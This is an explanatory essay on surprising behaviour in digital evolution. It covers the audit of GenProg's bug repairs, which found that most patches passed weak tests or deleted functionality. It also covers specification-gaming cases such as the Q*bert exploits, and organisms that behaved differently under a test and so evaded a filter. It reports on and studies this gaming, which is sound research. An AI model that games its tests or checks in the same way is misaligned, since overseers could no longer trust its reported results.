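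A third project limited the processor time each program could use, so that none would run indefinitely. GenProg evolved programs that slept forever, which met the limit because a sleeping program uses no processor time. A limit on elapsed time would have caught them.

Lehman and colleagues report that in all three cases the researchers changed the fitness function or banned the behavior, and eventually got better programs. Someone who knew only these stories might think GenProg's failures were too absurd to miss.

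### The audit of 2015

In 2012 Claire Le Goues, Weimer, Forrest and a colleague reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large real programs, at a cost of about $8 each. They made the patches and the testing software public. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, used this material to check the repairs, along with those of two related systems, RSRepair and AE. They worked in three stages:

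1. They applied each patch, recompiled the program and ran it on the inputs from the original tests.
2. They compared its output with the correct output, and called the patch "plausible" if every output was right.
3. They studied each plausible patch to determine whether it really removed the bug, and compared it with the fix that human programmers had made. For each plausible patch that they judged incorrect, they wrote a new test that exposed the error.

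The results, counted by bug, were:

| System | Reported as fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |

GenProg had produced 414 patches, with several for many of the bugs. Of these, 110 were plausible and 5 were correct. RSRepair had the same problem, although it tries patches at random instead of evolving them. The problem can arise in any search, evolutionary or not, that accepts whatever passes the tests.

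### Why wrong patches passed

The other 304 GenProg patches gave wrong output on the tests they were reported to pass. Qi and colleagues traced this to the testing software, which often checked a weaker condition than correct output.

Many of these patches were for the programming language PHP. The script that ran the PHP tests was itself written in PHP and ran on the patched copy, so a bad patch could disrupt the test as well as the program. The testing software also misread the status code that the script returned. By Unix convention, the upper eight bits of this code hold the program's own report, in which zero means success, and the lower bits record a crash. The testing software read only the upper bits, which could still be zero if a patch made PHP crash, and the crash then counted as a pass. Only 29 of the 196 PHP patches were plausible.

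The image library libtiff had a simpler problem. Of its 78 test scripts, 73 checked only that the program reported success, not that the image was right, and they let through 137 wrong patches out of 155. On these figures, PHP and libtiff account for all 304 implausible patches. Qi and colleagues believed that libtiff's own developers had written those scripts. Such a weak check is probably enough for a programmer who wants the software to work, because passing it isn't the programmer's only aim.

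Most of the plausible patches were wrong for another reason. Of the 110, 104 were equivalent to a single change that removed functionality. Typically, only one test used the faulty feature, so deleting the feature made that test pass without breaking any others. One group of libtiff patches removed a faulty check for oversized numbers, which reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code. Other patches left programs unable to do routine jobs, such as decompressing ordinary files.

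Qi and colleagues tested whether deletion alone could do as well by writing Kali, a program that can only remove functionality. It deletes code, forces a branch to go one way, or makes a function return early. Kali tried fewer than 1,700 patches for each bug it patched. It found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct ones for three, at least as many as any of the three systems it imitated.

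### Better tests did not produce better repairs

Qi and colleagues then repaired the testing software, added their new tests, and reran GenProg wherever it had produced an incorrect patch. It produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. When they added tests to catch those too and ran GenProg again, it produced no patches.

One likely reason is that GenProg could not create most of the correct patches. A rival system, SPR, could generate correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could create only three of those patches by copying and deleting statements. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces* (2016) also concludes that GenProg would probably never fix most of these bugs.

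The fitness function also provided little guidance for evolution. For most of the bugs, the original program failed only one test. If there are 100 tests, the broken program scores 99 and a successful repair scores 100, with no score in between for a partial repair. Selection can then do little until a passing patch appears by chance.

These reruns had less encouraging results than the three stories Lehman and colleagues tell. Correcting the score may have been enough in those projects, but in the audit it only stopped GenProg from finding wrong answers.

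### How much the stories leave out

By this count, 53 of the 55 reported repairs (about 96 percent) were failures, so the three well-known GenProg stories seem to greatly understate how often it failed. People probably retold those three because an empty list that counts as sorted is funnier than a missing overflow check in an image library.

The auditors had an interest in the outcome, because Fan Long and Martin Rinard were developing SPR. Their evidence is still strong, since every patch they rejected fails a specific test that anyone can run. They also point out that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to the software rather than errors. GenProg's own developers had chosen the benchmark as a large and unbiased sample.

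The 96 percent figure applies to GenProg, the case for which somebody did the counting, and not to digital evolution in general. A patch that deletes a rarely used feature can be harder to recognize as wrong than a walking robot that slides on its face.

In a study before the audit, programmers answered questions about code containing some of these GenProg patches. The study concluded that they could maintain code patched by GenProg as accurately as code patched by humans, and with less effort. Qi and colleagues found no indication that any of the programmers thought the patches were incorrect. The questions were about maintenance, so a programmer could answer them without checking whether the bug was gone.

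The audit was possible only because GenProg's developers had published their patches. Qi and colleagues also wanted to examine a system called PAR, but could not obtain its patches despite repeated requests.

### The response in repair research

Weimer gave Qi and colleagues feedback on a draft of their paper. They say that, as they understood it, the benchmark's developers knew about the faults in the testing software and were correcting them. When Qi's group submitted the paper, the developers had fixed the PHP crash problem, but the libtiff scripts still checked only for reported success.

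*Automatic Repair of Real Bugs*, published the same year (2015), reported a less extreme result. The researchers rewrote GenProg and Kali for Java and ran them, along with a third system, Nopol, on 224 bugs. They examined 42 plausible patches by hand and found that eight were undoubtedly correct. The rewritten versions may not behave exactly like the originals, and only one person judged each patch. But 8 in 42 is still a low rate, and it comes from different programs and a different research group.

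Distinguishing plausible patches from correct ones became standard. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) notes that earlier studies had seldom measured correctness, and lists several tools that generate extra tests to catch wrong patches. Other researchers were training models to predict whether a patch is correct from its code. *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018) describes two common ways for researchers to judge their own system's patches, which are to inspect them or to run an independent set of automatically generated tests. Inspection relies on people judging their own system, and generated tests can miss errors just as the original tests did. Still, one test generator, DiffTGen, identified incorrect patches from both GenProg and Kali.

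### Networks that ignored what they were eating

GenProg's tests covered too few situations, while an experiment by Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune presented situations in too regular an order. They were studying catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old knowledge when it learns something new. Their evolved networks saw a series of objects and received a reward or a punishment for eating each one. Each generation, the researchers changed which objects were poisonous so that the networks would have to learn this during their lifetimes instead of inheriting it.

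Lehman and colleagues report that some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. Closer analysis revealed that food and poison always alternated. The networks had evolved to reverse their most recent reward, so they ate every other object without identifying any of them.

When food and poison strictly alternate, this rule is right every time once it has started correctly. If each object is equally likely to be food or poison whatever came before it, the rule is right only half the time on average. The researchers solved the problem by randomizing the order.

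The researchers could not have detected the problem from the scores alone, because a network that really learned would also have scored well. They became suspicious because the networks looked too simple for the task. They could also have found the problem by hiding the objects from the networks and checking whether performance dropped.

### Designs that experts would never have considered

A score can also leave out requirements that seem too obvious to write down. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that performed twice as well as two families of designs that an earlier study had found to be probably optimal. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

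William Punch worked with physicists who wanted a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms, something like the hollow molecules known as buckyballs. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, and evolution minimized the energy calculated by the model. The result had extremely low energy because all the atoms were at the same point. When the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, Punch's team asked why the model had allowed it. The physicists corrected the model, but evolution found another very low-energy arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

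This is an example of extremal Goodhart. A model can be accurate for atoms at realistic distances but give a meaningless energy when the distance is zero. Physicists would have no reason to test that case, because real atoms can't overlap completely.

Marc Schoenauer's group tried to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. They scored each candidate structure by a standard geological criterion based on how the waves line up. Evolution produced structures with very high scores, which delighted the researchers. But the structures were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, and an expert then told the group that nobody with "even the smallest experience in seismic data" would accept them as solutions.

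Anyone can see that a 20-metre lens is impractical, but Schoenauer's group looked at their results and didn't know what was wrong until a geologist told them. Inspecting the output is therefore a weaker safeguard when the inspectors are experts in evolution rather than in the subject.

### Two bugs in Q*bert

In 2018 a team at the University of Freiburg evolved neural networks to play Atari games, a common benchmark for learning algorithms. Lehman and colleagues describe two bugs that the networks exploited in Q*bert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and avoids enemies.

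One exploit was already known. The player lured an enemy into jumping off the platform with it instead of finishing the first level. The game awarded points for killing the enemy but did not deduct a life for the player's death, so the player could repeat the jump until the test ended at 100,000 frames (about 28 minutes). Lehman and colleagues give no score for this exploit.

The other bug was new. If the player completed the first level by a particular sequence of moves, the game didn't go on to the next level. Instead, the platforms started to blink, and the player collected a huge number of points while moving around seemingly at random. This raised the best published score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's counter resets to zero after 99,999, so it must have reset about nine times.

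The game's original developers said they had not known about the bug, although they had worked on a different version. People had been playing Q*bert for decades without reporting it. The network did earn the record score under the game's rules, but the score is very weak evidence of how well it could play the game as its designers intended, which is presumably what most people would take the score to measure.

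### A solution that looked like a cheat

Researchers sometimes suspect an exploit and turn out to be wrong. Babak Hodjat was testing a system called EC-Star on the multiplexer problem, in which a program receives several data signals and an address, and must output the signal that the address selects. The evolved solutions had fewer rules than the task seemed to require. Hodjat's team assumed the fitness calculation had a bug, but when they tested one of the solutions on every possible input, it was correct every time.

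The solution was shorter because the system evaluated the rules in a fixed order. Take a tiny multiplexer with one address digit and two data digits. If the order of the rules doesn't matter, a simple set needs four of them:

- address 0 and first signal 1: output 1
- address 0 and first signal 0: output 0
- address 1 and second signal 1: output 1
- address 1 and second signal 0: output 0

If the system stops at the first rule that applies, it needs only three rules: the two that output 1, followed by "otherwise output 0". The last rule can be short because the system reaches it only when neither of the others applies.

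Hodjat's team could settle the question because a multiplexer has a limited number of inputs, eight in this small example. A program like PHP accepts endlessly many inputs, so no comparable test exists, which is partly why a wrong patch can pass for a correct one for years.

### Junk code that protected programs

Early researchers in genetic programming were surprised that their evolved programs kept getting longer, a problem unrelated to the score. Eventually the programs took so long to run that evolution became very slow. The researchers found that they could remove much of the code without changing what the programs did. They called this growth "bloat".

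Bloat can spread because mutations that land in junk code leave the working code intact. Suppose two programs have the same score and 20 working instructions each, but one has 20 junk instructions and the other has 180. If every offspring gets one random change, and any change to a working instruction does damage, then half of the shorter program's offspring are undamaged, compared with 90 percent of the longer program's. The longer program has 1.8 times as many undamaged offspring per generation, and about 19 times as many undamaged descendants after five generations.

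Junk code protects working code only if the number of changes doesn't increase with the length of the program. If each instruction had its own fixed chance of mutating, the junk would give no protection. In Aevol, where a longer genome probably also meant more rearrangements, selection for robustness made genomes shrink instead.

Besides taking extra computing time, the protection makes helpful mutations rarer along with harmful ones, because only one change in ten affects a working instruction in the longer program. Lehman and colleagues compare this with the digital organisms that evolved to stop mutating.

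## The published collection of 2018 and how its surprises were noticed

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* is a collection of 32 anecdotes that first appeared as a preprint in 2018. Lehman and colleagues published it in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020. Without it, few outsiders would have heard of Punch's overlapping carbon atoms or learned how close Knibbe came to dismissing her result on genome size. Before the paper appeared, researchers passed on most such stories by word of mouth, often as comic relief in talks. The accounts are short, but there are enough to compare how people first noticed that something unplanned had happened.

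### How the organizers gathered the stories

Elizabeth Ostrowski suggested the idea for the collection in the Digital Evolution lab at Michigan State University, more than a decade before the preprint. The organizers, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic, sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists in the field and received 90 submissions. From these they chose what they called a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone who co-authored a chosen submission became a co-author of the paper, which has 53 authors.

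The 2018 collection drew on the people who had run the experiments, many of whom supplied scores or videos. The organizers call the result fact-checked, though they don't describe the checks. Some details differ from older records. In Feldt's 2002 account, the perfect aircraft brakes resulted from an undefined number, while in the collection they resulted from a number overflowing to zero. Thompson's measurements show that his tone discriminator worked over a wider range of temperatures than the collection suggests. Neither difference changes the main point of either story.

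The offer of authorship probably encouraged people to write in, but it rewarded them for having a story, and people whose runs had all gone as expected had nothing to send. The organizers' own circle may also be overrepresented, since Clune or Misevic had worked on at least seven of the 32 cases. The call went out to mailing lists, so it probably missed people who had left the field long before.

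### Why such events seldom reach print

Experienced researchers knew that such surprises happened, but Lehman and colleagues say that the academic literature hardly mentions them. One reason they give is that surprise is subjective, and many scientists think it has no place in a paper. Another is that the behavior usually had nothing to do with the research question, or got in its way. They add that papers conventionally report only the final successful experiments, and that reviewers often punish authors who depart from this. Software Engineering Daily's podcast page *Digital Evolution with Joel Lehman, Dusan Misevic, and Jeff Clune* says that researchers usually throw such results away.

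The networks that ate every other object show how easily a surprise can go unreported. Ellefsen's team fixed the problem by randomizing the order of food and poison, and a paper about catastrophic forgetting could have left it out without losing anything. An odd run can also go unreported without anyone deciding to omit it, because it becomes one data point among fifty.

If these reasons are right, some kinds of surprise are much more likely to go unreported than others. A biologist can publish overlapping genes as a finding, while an engineer whose robot exploits the simulated floor fixes the floor without publishing the exploit. Published papers therefore probably underreport exploits and misspecified scores more than good new solutions. Readers also can't tell how many versions of a fitness function researchers discarded before one worked. Lehman and his co-authors advise newcomers to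 keep this in mind when they adopt a published technique.

### A famous story that nobody can trace

In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind published a list of about 30 examples of specification gaming, and readers later sent in about 20 more. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behavior that meets an objective as written but misses the outcome its designer intended. The list covers other kinds of machine learning as well as evolution, and it leaves out solutions that are merely surprising. Krakovna took many entries from existing lists, including the one by Lehman and his co-authors, so a case that appears in both places still has only one source.

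Sources matter because a story can spread without one. In the best-known example, the US Army supposedly trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs. It worked perfectly, but then somebody realized that all the tank pictures had been taken in one kind of weather, and the network had learned to recognize the weather. The writer Gwern Branwen spent years looking for the original experiment. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* he collects versions of the story published since the early 1990s and concludes that the experiment probably never happened.

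The versions disagree on almost every detail. The tanks are American in some and Soviet in others, and they were photographed on a sunny day or a cloudy one, depending on the version. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky blamed two rolls of film that had been developed differently. One man remembered that the version he heard in 1984 was about pigeons.

Branwen traces the story to a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled asking at a conference talk in the early 1960s about a network that detected tanks. Fredkin had pointed out that the picture with tanks was sunny and the one without was cloudy, and suggested that the network had learned only to tell bright from dim. He did not claim that anyone had confirmed this. Branwen thinks the talk was about a project by Laveen Kanal and a colleague. The project's Army sponsor classified the final reports, so the researchers could not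 publish an answer. They had also designed their image processing to remove overall brightness, which makes the supposed mistake unlikely.

This is a reconstruction, and another military project could have gone wrong in the way the story describes. But most versions can't be true, because they contradict each other, and people who retold the story clearly made it sound more certain. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus called it a "legend" in a 1992 article, but Hubert Dreyfus left that word out of his book the same year.

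A similar story about wolves changed even faster. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that recognized wolves by the snow in the picture, to test whether people could spot the flaw. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* cites a writer who was retelling it as an accident by 2017.

The tank story is much like the stories in the collection, in which a system scores too well, somebody checks, and the reason turns out to be absurd. Its plausibility is therefore no evidence that it happened. The stories in the collection are attributed to named researchers, and most also come with a citation to a paper. In the 2026 sequel, Dharna and colleagues list the source of every anecdote.

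### What 32 good stories leave out

Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution. They may well be right, but the collection can't show how common, because nobody counted the experiments in which nothing surprising happened. Ninety submissions would mean a surprise in about one in 11 experiments if the people who received the call had run 1,000 between them, but about one in 1,100 if they had run 100,000. The surprises occurred in many unrelated systems, which suggests that no single piece of faulty software caused them all. The true number of surprises must also be higher than 90, since some people will have missed a surprise, forgotten it or not answered the call.

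The organizers left out 58 of the 90 submissions and don't give their criteria. A "greatest hits" collection presumably favors stories that are funny and easy to explain. It also seems to favor surprises whose cause somebody worked out, since nearly all the published ones fit that description, with the second Q\*bert bug as a partial exception. Layzell's oscillators, which he never fully explained, are not in the collection.

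All the surprises are also self-reported, and hindsight bias can make readers underestimate how surprising the results were. In a related point about her list, Krakovna has said that people tend to respond to a single example by proposing to close that loophole, but that this answer is less convincing after 50 examples.

Hindsight bias can affect the researchers too. The organizers consider experimenters well placed to report their own surprise, which is reasonable when the surprise is recent, but some of these accounts describe events 20 years earlier. Hindsight could have made the researchers remember less surprise than they felt, while years of telling the story at conferences could have made them remember more. *Surprise* (2013), a psychology paper, argues that outcomes are surprising when they are hard to explain, and suggests that felt surprise may depend on whether somebody has asked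 for an explanation. Most of the researchers had known the explanation for years by the time they wrote to Lehman.

Few of the stories include a prediction written down beforehand, which would settle what the researcher expected, but sometimes the experiment itself is good evidence. Ofria would hardly have built a filter to stop copying rates from improving if he had expected them to improve despite it.

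### The survey that nobody seems to have run

Lehman and his co-authors propose a survey to measure how often researchers in digital evolution are surprised. They add that recording physiological signals while people work could go beyond self-reports, though this would probably be expensive. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a survey.

The closest recent work, *The Serendiptionnaire* (Binst and Smets, 2026), concerns a different group of people, users of recommender systems such as Instagram and Spotify. Binst and Smets developed a questionnaire about serendipity for these users. Over three rounds, they interviewed 27 people who were filling it in, and reworded the questions until respondents understood them as intended. Earlier studies each used different questions, about surprise, novelty or interest, so their results were hard to compare.

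A survey of researchers would have the same problem. Binst and Smets distinguish between not expecting to come across something at all and being surprised by its content. Digital evolution has both kinds. Ofria did not expect copying rates to rise, whereas Watson's team expected robots to reach the lamp but not to drive there in loops. If a survey asked only about "unexpected results", some people would probably count the looping robots and others wouldn't.

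The survey would also need to cover how many projects each person had run and how many had gone as expected. That would give a rough rate of noticed surprises, but it couldn't count the behaviors that nobody had noticed.

### What first caught somebody's attention

The collection can at least show how people noticed the surprises they reported. Lehman and his co-authors don't number their anecdotes, so the total of 32 depends partly on interpretation. It includes the paper's 27 headed stories and five more cases from co-authors that share a heading with another story: Krčah's jumpers, Punch's carbon atoms, Schoenauer's rocks, Cheney's vibrating robots and Moriarty's arm. It excludes Thompson's circuit, which the paper mentions only for comparison.

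Each case has one code, based on the first thing that, according to the collection, made anyone treat the outcome as odd or worth explaining. If the collection describes a behavior but not how anyone noticed it, the code is "not stated", even where it would be easy to guess. The coding uses no other sources, so anyone can repeat it with the paper alone.

| First sign | Number | Cases |
|---|---|---|
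| A score too good or too early | 5 | Krčah's jumpers, GenProg, Ofria's copying rates, Feldt's aircraft brakes, a step-counting organism |
| A result thought impossible | 3 | Ellefsen's nearly unconnected networks, an elbow-walking robot, Hodjat's short multiplexer |
| Unexpected slowness | 2 | Moriarty's arm, bloated programs |
| Looking at a candidate | 2 | Krčah's vestigial fin, a picture of a car |
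| An outside expert's objection | 3 | Punch's carbon atoms, Schoenauer's rocks, doubled genomes in Avida |
| A colleague's remark | 2 | Knibbe's genome sizes, Frénoy's overlapping genes |
| A planned analysis or test | 3 | The path to EQU, Bentley's tables and music, art by the Innovation Engine |
| Not stated | 12 | Sims's falling creatures, Sims's swimmers and jumpers, Cheney's vibrating robots, Cheney's animal-like gaits, NERO, the forced gripper, Mitri's robots, Watson's robots, the thick lens, tic-tac-toe, Q\*bert, Tierra |

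In an Avida experiment by Laura Grabowski and colleagues, organisms followed a trail of nutrients and lost points for stepping off it. They couldn't sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best organism to go one step too far. But one run produced an organism with a perfect score. It had evolved to count its steps and stop exactly at the end, which presumably works only if the trail is always the same length.

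The car appeared on Picbreeder, a website where people evolve images by choosing which ones to breed. Kenneth Stanley was breeding pictures from an alien face when he noticed that its eyes had moved down and now looked like wheels. In the planned tests, by contrast, the researchers were looking for the result and were surprised to get it. Professional designers had told Peter Bentley that a computer could not invent even a table, and he set out to evolve one. A juried student exhibition at the University of Wyoming accepted a piece made by the Innovation Engine, an algorithm that evolves images. The piece was among the 21.3 percent of submissions that won an award.

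Some cases could go in another row. Ofria's copying rates would also fit under results thought impossible, and moving them there would leave four cases in each of the top two rows. Researchers may have noticed that their bloated programs were getting longer before noticing that the programs were slow. For GenProg, only the story of the deleted text files includes a first sign, which was the sudden appearance of many perfect scores.

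The largest row contains the 12 cases for which the collection doesn't include how the surprise was noticed. Eight of them are strange movements that somebody could have seen on a screen or in a robot pen. If people discovered all eight by watching, looking at a candidate would account for ten of the 32 cases, more than any other method. That isn't a safe assumption, because Krčah's somersaults are also a strange movement, and his first clue was a score. For Tierra, one of the 12, Levy's history adds that Ray noticed the surprise in a bar chart of program lengths.

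Watching the robots was also important after the first sign of a surprise. Krčah saw an implausible score, Moriarty and Miikkulainen saw a fivefold delay, and Cully's team saw a successful walk in a category for robots whose feet never touched the ground. Each then looked at the robot and found out why. They could use these numbers to choose which robots to watch, so they didn't have to watch thousands of candidates.

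In five of the 20 cases where the first sign of the surprise is stated, the researchers needed help from other people: Punch's physicists, Schoenauer's geologist, the reviewers of the Avida paper, Duret in the corridor, and Frénoy's colleagues at the lab meeting. Only Knibbe's conversation with Duret happened by chance, since peer review and lab meetings are meant for other people to comment on the work.

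### What it takes to notice

These cases suggest five conditions that an unplanned behavior has to meet before anybody else can learn of it.

- The behavior leaves a trace. Lenski's group could find the harmful mutations on the way to EQU because Avida had saved every ancestor.
- Somebody looks at the trace. Frénoy found the overlapping genes because he read genomes by hand.
- The person has an expectation that the behavior violates. Moriarty and Miikkulainen had earlier runs to compare with the slow ones.
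- Somebody involved has enough knowledge to recognize what it means. Schoenauer's group was delighted with its piles of rocks until a geologist saw them.
- Somebody reports it.

A surprising behavior is reported only if all five conditions are met, which can be unlikely even if each condition is likely. If the conditions were independent and each had an 80 percent chance, only about a third of the behaviors (0.8⁵) would be reported. The 80 percent figure is hypothetical, and the conditions probably aren't independent, because a researcher with a clear expectation is also more likely to look.

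The collection can't show which of the five conditions fails most often, because every case in it met all of them. Most of its near misses involve a lack of knowledge, as with Knibbe, Frénoy and Schoenauer. This could be misleading, because researchers can report a result they almost failed to recognize, but not one they missed because they never looked.

### Luck or good laboratory practice?

Many of these researchers could fairly say that their discoveries took more than luck, since they plotted scores, compared runs, watched videos and showed their results to colleagues. The counts partly support this. In 13 of the 20 cases with a stated first sign, that sign was a score, an apparent impossibility, a slowdown or the result of a planned analysis. Another competent group would probably have noticed most of these signs, especially one as hard to overlook as a nearly tenfold improvement in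 jumping.

The objection is weaker for the other seven cases. The Avida researchers had already analyzed their data and submitted their paper, and different reviewers might not have questioned the two groups. Duret could comment on the non-coding DNA only because Knibbe mentioned a pattern that she considered trivial.

Careful researchers can also miss a great deal. GenProg's developers were unusually open with their patches, but only another group's audit showed that nearly all the reported repairs were wrong. Lehman and his co-authors advise researchers to look at their simulated solutions regularly and to search for ways a candidate could exploit the setup, which suggests that not everyone already does. Even if careful work revealed most of the known surprises, nobody has measured how many surprises careful researchers miss.

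### How many runs to inspect

A researcher who inspects only some runs can easily miss a rare behavior. Suppose the behavior occurs in a fraction *f* of independent runs, and the researcher inspects *k* of them at random. Each inspected run lacks the behavior with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance that all of them lack it is (1 − *f*)ᵏ. If the behavior occurs in 1 percent of runs and the researcher inspects 30, the chance of missing it is 0.99³⁰, or about 74 percent.

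| Runs with the behavior | Chance of a miss, 30 inspected | 100 inspected | 300 inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 74% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 90% | 74% |

A researcher who inspects *n* runs and finds nothing can use the same formula to estimate an upper limit on *f*. Setting (1 − *f*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the rate at which *n* clean runs would have only a 5 percent chance. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *f*) is about −*f* for small *f*, this limit is about 3/*n*. At 95 percent confidence, 30 clean runs therefore show only that the behavior occurs in less than about 10 percent of runs. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 clean runs.

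The runs have to be independent. Creatures from the same population are usually close relatives, so looking at 300 creatures from one run may reveal little more than looking at one.

The inspector also has to recognize the behavior. If a fraction *f* of runs show it and the inspector recognizes it only a fraction *d* of the time, the chance of missing it in *k* inspected runs rises to (1 − *fd*)ᵏ. With *f* at 1 percent, *d* at one half and 30 runs, that chance is 86 percent. For Schoenauer's group, *d* was close to zero until the geologist arrived, so inspecting more rocks would not have helped.

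Like Sims, researchers often inspect the best candidates instead of a random sample. This works well for finding exploits that raise the score, because selection favors them, but it is no better than random sampling for finding behaviors that don't affect the score.

### When the behavior depends on the test

The arithmetic also holds only if candidates behave the same way whether or not they are being tested. Ofria's organisms copied themselves quickly in the main environment but stalled when given the fixed numbers in his test.

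In such a case, the share of organisms that copy quickly in the main environment, *f*, can differ from the share that do so in the test, *t*. The chance that *k* tests find no fast copiers is (1 − *t*)ᵏ, which doesn't depend on *f*. If *t* is zero, no number of tests will find one. Three hundred tests without a fast copier would show that *t* is below about 1 percent, but *f* could still be anything up to 100 percent.

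Ofria's test made this much worse because it also determined which organisms survived. If only a few fast copiers stall on the test numbers, a researcher who is just observing will still find most of the fast copiers. Ofria's filter deleted the fast copiers it detected, so only those it missed could multiply.

More tests can help if the behavior varies at random. When Ofria randomized the inputs, some organisms performed a rewarding task only about half the time. One test would miss such an organism about half the time, but ten independent tests would all miss it only about once in 1,000. With the original fixed inputs, an organism that stalled in one test would have stalled in all ten.

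In that situation, changing the conditions is more useful than repeating the test. Layzell had to unplug the oscilloscope to learn that his circuits needed it, and Ofria's final fix was to track copying rates in the environment where the organisms actually lived.

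## Attempts to find surprises systematically, 1992 to 2026

Dharna and colleagues have set up an online repository for new anecdotes, so even in 2026 the record of unplanned behavior grows mainly when people notice it and report it. Since 1992, other researchers have tried to find surprises automatically. Some designed statistics that rise when evolution produces something new and useful. Others wrote search programs that look for candidates unlike those already found.

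### Counting how long a gene stays in use

The earliest of these statistics, evolutionary activity, measures whether a system is evolving at all. *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life* (Bedau and Packard, 1992) proposed it as the rate at which a population takes up new genes that it then keeps using. Change alone isn't enough to show that a system is evolving, because a turbulent fluid changes constantly without evolving, and junk DNA can accumulate in a population with no real effect.

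They tried it on simulated bugs that look for food on a 128-by-128 grid. A bug senses the food at five nearby points, at four levels each, so it can meet 4⁵, or 1,024, different situations. Its genome has a gene for each one, which sets how far the bug moves and in which direction. Moving uses up food. The measurement works like this:

1. Every gene has a counter that starts at zero and goes up by one each time the bug uses the gene.
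2. Offspring inherit the counter along with the gene, but a mutation in the gene resets it to zero.
3. Genes that waste food mostly disappear before their counters get far, because the bugs that carry them die or leave few offspring.
4. The researchers set a threshold, *u*₀, above the counts that useless genes usually reach. In one run they chose 75.
5. Evolutionary activity is the share of genes whose counters are just passing the threshold.

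If *P*(*t*, *u*) is the share of genes at time *t* that have been used at least *u* times, then activity is −∂*P*/∂*u* at the threshold *u*₀. For a threshold of 75, this is the share used at least 75 times minus the share used at least 76 times, which leaves the share used exactly 75 times. A gene that passed the threshold long ago no longer counts, so activity stays above zero only if useful new genes keep arriving.

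The result depends on what the researcher attaches the counters to. Counters on single genes can miss a benefit that comes from a new combination of old genes, and counters on stretches of DNA that do nothing can register activity when nothing useful is happening. Bedau and Packard pointed out both errors themselves.

### A control run with random selection

*A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997) uses a simpler counter that goes up by one for every time step in which a component exists, because nobody can count how often an extinct animal used a gene. A component can be a genotype in a simulation or a family of species in the fossil record.

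A genotype can also last a long time by luck. To separate luck from adaptation, the researchers ran a neutral version of each simulation, in which genotypes have no effect on survival. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, describe the procedure for Echo, John Holland's model of agents that fight, trade and mate:

1. Whenever an agent is born in Echo, a randomly chosen member of the neutral population reproduces.
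2. The offspring inherits its parent's genotype, which is only a label, unless a mutation gives it a new one. The mutation rate is the same as in Echo.
3. Whenever an agent dies in Echo, a randomly chosen member of the neutral population dies.
4. The researchers subtract the activity in the neutral run from the activity in Echo.

The Echo run and the neutral run have the same number of births and deaths at the same times, so if genotypes last longer in Echo, the difference is good evidence of selection. The comparison also replaces the threshold that Bedau and Packard had picked by eye. Low counts are relatively more common in the neutral run and high counts in Echo, so the researchers looked for the count that was equally common in both. In one run of five million time steps, it was about 210,000.

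They then sorted systems into three classes by the number of components present (diversity), the activity of components near that threshold (new activity), and the average count per component (mean activity).

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptation | bounded | zero | zero | every neutral run, and Echo at very high or low mutation rates |
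| 2: bounded adaptation | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo at moderate mutation rates with frequent interactions |
| 3: unbounded adaptation | unbounded | positive | bounded | the fossil record |

Echo fell into class 1 at very high mutation rates because almost every offspring had a new genotype, so no genotype could spread.

### Simulations compared with fossils

The 1997 comparison covered two simpler systems, Evita and Bugs. Evita is a world of self-copying programs that can't run each other's code, and Bugs is a later relative of the food-seeking bugs. In Evita, most improvements in copying speed came at the very beginning. In Bugs, at least three major innovations appeared in the first fifth of the run. After that, both populations drifted among genotypes that worked equally well.

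Bedau and colleagues used two fossil databases, one covering 7,111 families of all kinds and the other 3,358 families of marine animals. Diversity and total activity both grew faster than linearly from the Cambrian onward, despite mass extinctions. Neither simulation showed any long-term trend.

They had expected the same of Tierra. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* later reported that Bedau had applied the statistics to both Tierra and Echo, and that neither reached the top class. *Diversity Evolution* reported that every creative artificial system examined until then was bounded. These results count against Ray's hope that organisms would keep creating new opportunities for one another. Bedau and his colleagues thought such opportunities were what Evita and Bugs lacked, but Tierra had parasites, hyper-parasites and cheaters and still didn't reach the top class.

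The contrast with the fossil record is less certain than the table suggests. The fossil record has no neutral run, so Bedau and colleagues assumed that any family that left fossils must have been well adapted. Recent fossils are also more plentiful than old ones, which can make diversity appear to grow. A computer with room for 3,600 organisms can never contain more than 3,600 genotypes at once, so its diversity is limited whatever evolves. In their 1997 paper, Bedau and colleagues conceded that simulations might run out of room, but they doubted that larger worlds would change the pattern.

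Activity counters could have helped Ray find the genotypes in his genebank that lasted longer than chance would explain. He would still have had to read their code to learn that some were parasites.

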